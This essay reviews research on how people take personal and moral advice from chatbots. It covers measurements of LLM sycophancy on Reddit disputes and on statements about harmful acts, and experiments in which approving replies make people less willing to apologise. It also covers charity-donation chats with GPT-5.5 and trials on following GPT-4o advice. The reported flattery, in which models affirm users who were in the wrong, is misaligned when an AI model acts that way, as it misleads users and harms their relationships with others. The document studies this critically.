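Krügel and colleagues suggest asking a chatbot for alternative arguments, though they didn't test this. Doing so could help with the most serious fault in GPT-4o's selfish advice about the laptop, its failure to mention the promise to the uncle. A seller who asked for the opposing arguments would probably have read about that promise.

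## Live conversations about personal and moral decisions

In most experiments on moral advice, people read a few sentences about somebody else's problem. In a conversation about your own life, an adviser can work out from your messages what you hope to hear. Suppose the daughter quarrels with the cousin who called her selfish, and asks an LLM whether she went too far. The LLM gets only her side of the story, and may tell her she did nothing wrong because that is true, or because it would say so to almost anyone, including her cousin. The tendency to affirm what people already think or have done, whatever its merits, is called sycophancy. Sycophantic advice should be especially hard to recognise, because an adviser who agrees with you seems accurate if you never learn the right answer.

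### How often LLMs take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 LLMs approve of what people say they have done or plan to do. Some of the messages came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and other users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The researchers used only posts where the vote went against the poster.

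| Messages | Number | Approval from people | Approval from LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts whose writers lost the vote | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful or dishonest acts | 6,560 | no comparison | 47% |

The 87% figure depends on the "48%" gap they report for requests for advice being in percentage points, as their chart suggests. Their headline figure, that LLMs affirm people 49% more often than humans do, seems to be the average of 48, 51 and 47. Only the first of these compares LLMs with people who could have taken either side.

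The percentages for advice requests and harmful acts also leave out answers that didn't clearly approve or disapprove. For a typical model, only about 29% of answers to advice requests were clear enough to count, so LLMs openly approved in roughly a quarter of all answers to these requests. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the unclear answers in various ways.

The 51% is hard to interpret because the LLMs had to choose between two verdicts, and a model choosing at random would have sided with about half of the writers. Distinguishing sycophancy from poor judgement would also require posts whose writers had won the vote. A sycophantic model would side with nearly all of those writers, and a model choosing at random would side with about half. The human figure of 0% is artificial because it describes the outcome of the vote, not individual judgements. A person who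 agreed with the majority on 85% of these posts would have sided with 15% of the writers.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, raise a different objection. Most of the human answers came from Reddit, where people tend to argue, so the comparison may make ordinary advisers look harsher than they are. Cheng and colleagues reply that their results hold when LLMs are compared with other standards, such as the judgements of paid online workers. But those workers were also judging strangers, and a friend might be gentler. The objection affects estimates of how much more sycophantic LLMs are than people, but not experiments on how approval affects the person who receives it.

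### Quarrels, imagined and real

Cheng and colleagues ran three such experiments, with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts. Reddit voters had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had disagreed. Participants read a reply that either took the writer's side or said the writer was wrong.

In the remaining experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their past with GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or the opposite. The table shows the effect of approval compared with disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

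| | Imagined quarrel | Imagined quarrel, with the source named | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the advice's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People rated approving advice 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted its source more. An earlier preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported only two of the experiments, with 1,604 participants, and the difference in quality was about 9% in both.

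Nobody knows who was right in the real quarrels, but the researchers could still detect error because they assigned GPT-4o's verdict at random, as in the study where philosophers read trolley cases in different orders. People who got the approving verdict had no better case on average than the others, yet they ended up a point more sure of themselves.

For the imagined quarrels, people preferred the worse advice if the Reddit vote is taken as correct. The vote is a weak standard here because the study used only four posts, and the researchers had picked cases where GPT-4o disagreed with the voters, which may have been less clear-cut than most.

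Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the imagined quarrel. About 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an approving one. This may be partly because the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. If the LLM doesn't mention how the cousin saw things, the daughter may not consider it.

In the experiment that named a source, participants read the same replies but believed that either a person or an AI system had written them. They rated the advice 0.64 points higher in quality and trusted its writer more when they believed a person had written it. The supposed source did not significantly change how much the advice influenced them, which fits the laboratory evidence that labels affect trust more than judgement. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026)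 reports a similar result for warnings about sycophancy.

### A bonus for approval or a penalty for criticism

Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that always approved with one that always disapproved. They left out a neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Without that comparison, the gap in ratings could mean that people overrate flattery, that they resent a chatbot telling them they behaved badly, or both.

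*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) includes a study in which 391 people discussed a personal situation with an AI system that actively agreed with them or with one that stayed impartial and offered several perspectives. People felt more understood and validated by the agreeing system, but they rated the two systems about equally for practical advice and new perspectives (a difference of 0.07 standard deviations).

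In another study, 500 people tried three unlabeled systems: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. Most (54.6%) said they most wanted to keep talking to the agreeing system. They tended to choose it because they felt it understood them best and found it easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging system were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

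*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) also found that users trusted an "objective" version of a chatbot less than the ordinary version (3.73 against 4.26) and were less satisfied with it. But they didn't rate the deliberately sycophantic versions significantly differently from the ordinary one. Much of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from users rating a chatbot lower for criticizing them. Or ordinary chatbots may already agree with people so much that more agreement makes little difference.

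The harm to people's judgement may also be smaller when the alternative is a neutral adviser. In a further study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with an agreeing system did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral system. They measured different outcomes from Cheng and colleagues, so both results can be right.

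People can notice sycophancy when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than other chatbots. With a difference that large, a randomly chosen rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of another chatbot about 95% of the time.

Noticing it unprompted seems to be harder. Cheng and colleagues found that participants called the approving and disapproving versions objective or fair about equally often. Each participant had used only one version, while Ibrahim's 500 participants could compare three. The daughter could make such a comparison by starting a new conversation and describing the quarrel as her cousin would. If the LLM then sides with the cousin, she will know that its first verdict was worth little.

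Sycophancy also went unnoticed in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), where novices trying to fix machine learning models saw no difference in helpfulness or reliability between a more and a less sycophantic chatbot. One of them was sure that his model was not overfitting, which means learning its examples too closely to cope with new ones. When the less sycophantic chatbot told him that it was overfitting, he kept his opinion and gave the chatbot a low score for reliability. He had judged the advice by his own mistaken belief, and in a moral dispute no one could have shown him the right answer afterwards.

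### Dividing £97 with a charity

To compare LLMs with human advisers under the same conditions, Maier and colleagues set up live text chats about a real decision. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides mosquito nets, if they won. The experiment went like this:

1. One group decided without advice. Everyone else first named an amount that didn't bind them.
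2. They discussed the decision with either GPT-5.5 or another participant, whom the researchers had assigned to be an adviser. Both kinds of adviser received similar instructions, and neither was told to agree.
3. They made their final decision and rated the advice.

The final sample of 572 people includes the human advisers, so only about 420 of them made a decision about the money.

| | GPT-5.5 | Another participant | No advice |
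|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the advice's quality | 3.72 | 2.63 | |
| Chats in which the adviser affirmed the person's choice | 87% | 47% | |
| Average words from the adviser | 525 | 65 | |
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |

The difference in rated quality is large (d = 0.89). About 74% of the time, ignoring ties, a randomly chosen person who had talked to GPT-5.5 would give a higher rating than one who had talked to a human. People also found GPT-5.5 more rational, trustworthy and convincing.

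Sycophancy probably explains only a little of this. Among those who talked to GPT-5.5, how much it seemed to agree with them had a correlation of 0.25 with how highly they rated its advice, which accounts for about 6% of the differences in ratings. GPT-5.5 was also much more likely than the human advisers to give facts about the charity and reasons for its suggestions. Someone who wants to know what a mosquito net costs has good reason to prefer an adviser who can tell them. The human advisers were strangers with no special knowledge of charities, so the result is weak evidence of how GPT-5.5 would compare with a wise friend.

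The gap between 87% and 47% supports the claim that LLMs affirm people more than humans do, even outside Reddit, although an adviser who writes eight times as many words also has more chances to affirm something. The gap isn't comparable with Cheng's main figures, because Maier and colleagues also counted implicit affirmation, such as helping someone carry out a plan without questioning it. Cheng and colleagues left this out of their main measure because they couldn't reliably distinguish it from a neutral reply.

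Only 3% of the human advisers and none of the LLMs challenged the person's choice. This gives some support to the objection about Reddit, although an adviser has less to object to when someone keeps part of a lottery prize than when someone mistreats a relative.

Only 64% of the people who talked to a human believed their adviser was human, even though the researchers had told them there was no deception. Everyone who talked to GPT-5.5 knew it was an AI. When Maier and colleagues looked only at people who believed they had a human adviser, the main results were the same. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because clumsy writing may have made people more likely to believe their adviser was human.

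Donations didn't differ reliably between the groups, but this doesn't show that advice had no effect. The results are consistent with GPT-5.5 having lowered donations by as much as £10, or raised them by about £1, compared with no advice. Maier and colleagues calculate that the data are 2.4 times as likely if there was no difference as under the alternative they considered, which is weak evidence. The evidence that GPT-5.5 and human advisers led to equal donations is somewhat stronger, with a ratio of 5.2. Only people with an adviser had to state an amount first, which may have made them stick to it.

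### Saying that you followed the advice

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, report a trial run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They recruited 2,302 people representative of the British population. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked to it about hobbies. About 95% answered questions again two to three weeks later.

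By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies.

These figures depend on people's memory of whether they followed the advice. Someone who already planned to see a doctor before GPT-4o suggested it might honestly say she had followed its advice. Others may say yes because they think the researchers want them to. Many people in the hobby group also said yes after only a casual chat, but subtracting their percentage from the other group's would not give the real effect, because GPT-4o made suggestions about hobbies too, and trying a new recipe is easier than asking for a promotion.

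Even a perfect record of what people did would not show whether they could tell good advice from bad unless some of the advice was bad. The researchers sensibly used a filter, based on the judgements of doctors, counsellors and career coaches, to remove harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without it, only 22 of the 2,302 people would have received a harmful reply. If nearly all the advice was sound, the quarter who ignored it may have made a bigger mistake than those who followed it. However, the filter did not check for advice that was harmless but useless.

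People followed advice about serious matters almost as readily as advice about trivial ones. Luettgau and colleagues worry that users fail to adjust their reliance to the stakes. They found no sign that GPT-4o's advice was more often harmful when the stakes were high, so people did not necessarily misjudge its quality. Following it so readily may still have been rash, because a bad suggestion about a marriage does more harm than one about a recipe.

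The trial also measured well-being by combining ten questionnaires into one score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference was −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04.

Well-being, one of the later outcomes used to judge advice when there is no agreed answer, is an insensitive measure here. If good advice raised the well-being of one person in 20 by half a standard deviation, the average would rise by only 0.025, assuming the usual scale for such scores. The trial would have missed a rise that small. Good advice can also make people unhappy for a while, for example if it persuades them to leave a partner or have a lump examined. Everyone in the trial talked to GPT-4o about something, so the trial can't show how they would have felt without a conversation.

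People who said they had followed the advice did report greater well-being than those who hadn't. But the benefit was no larger for personal advice than for tips about hobbies, so the quality of the personal advice probably didn't cause it. People who were ready to change something in their lives may have been more likely both to act on a suggestion and to feel better a few weeks later.

### Five days with a chatbot

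An LLM with access to your personal information might give better advice, or might only seem to. When Luettgau and colleagues gave GPT-4o people's personal details, the share who said they had followed its advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested personalisation over a longer period. On five consecutive days, 992 people discussed a relationship topic with a chatbot. The chatbot had summaries of their earlier conversations, a profile based on a questionnaire, or no personal information.

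People rated the chatbot as more competent and more useful each day, with each rating rising by about half a point in total. Ratings rose as fast for the chatbot that knew nothing about them, which started afresh every morning and so couldn't have learned to advise them better. People may have learned to ask better questions, or grown more confident in the chatbot after several good conversations. But the rise might also reflect only familiarity, and nobody measured whether the advice improved. The topic also changed each day, which makes the days harder to compare.

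Personalisation made people less inclined to take the advice on the first day. The chatbot's memories of them can't have caused this, because the version with a memory had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the cause was that version's instructions on how to personalise. The result doesn't contradict Luettgau's, since people's willingness to take advice minutes after hearing it may differ from what they recall weeks later.

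The researchers also tested whether participants relied on the chatbot when it was wrong. Participants thought they could earn a bonus by giving plausible new uses for a household object, and the chatbot suggested some that were impossible. Those who had used a personalised version of the chatbot accepted about as many impossible suggestions as those who hadn't. This is one of the few measures in studies of personal advice that can detect people accepting bad advice, though an impossible use for an object is much easier to spot than bad advice about a marriage.

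### Intentions, reports and payments

Approval from an LLM made people less willing to apologise, and most people said they had acted on an LLM's advice, yet talking to one had no clear effect on how much money people chose to donate. These findings differ partly because they concern different outcomes. People could tell a researcher whether they would apologise without having to do it, and in Cheng's live chats the quarrel was already in the past. Reports of following advice depend on memory and on what people count as following it. Donating would have cost participants money, but only if they won the lottery.

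AI advice can change what people do as well as what they say. In the die-rolling experiment by Leib and colleagues, AI-written advice to lie led people to claim more money. That advice pushed everyone in one direction. Cheng's two versions of GPT-4o gave opposite verdicts, so any influence they had would increase the difference between the two groups.

When Maier's advisers suggested an amount to give, GPT-5.5 suggested £36.70 on average and the human advisers £35.90. People who followed either would have given about the same, however persuasive each adviser was.

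When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 directly how to divide the money, without a conversation, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation with a person, it suggested giving away less than half. Maier and colleagues think it was accommodating the person's point of view. That may have been good advice, since few moral views require someone to give away an entire prize. But an adviser who adapts to people's existing plans will tend to leave them unchanged, and a comparison with no advice will then show no effect. People who get such advice miss the correction a franker adviser might have given them, and measuring that loss would require a third adviser who argued for giving away the whole £97.

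A similar test for quarrels would need a neutral adviser and a record of what people did next. Researchers could talk to participants during a quarrel, then contact both sides a month later. If one person remembered apologising, the other could say whether it had sounded like an apology.
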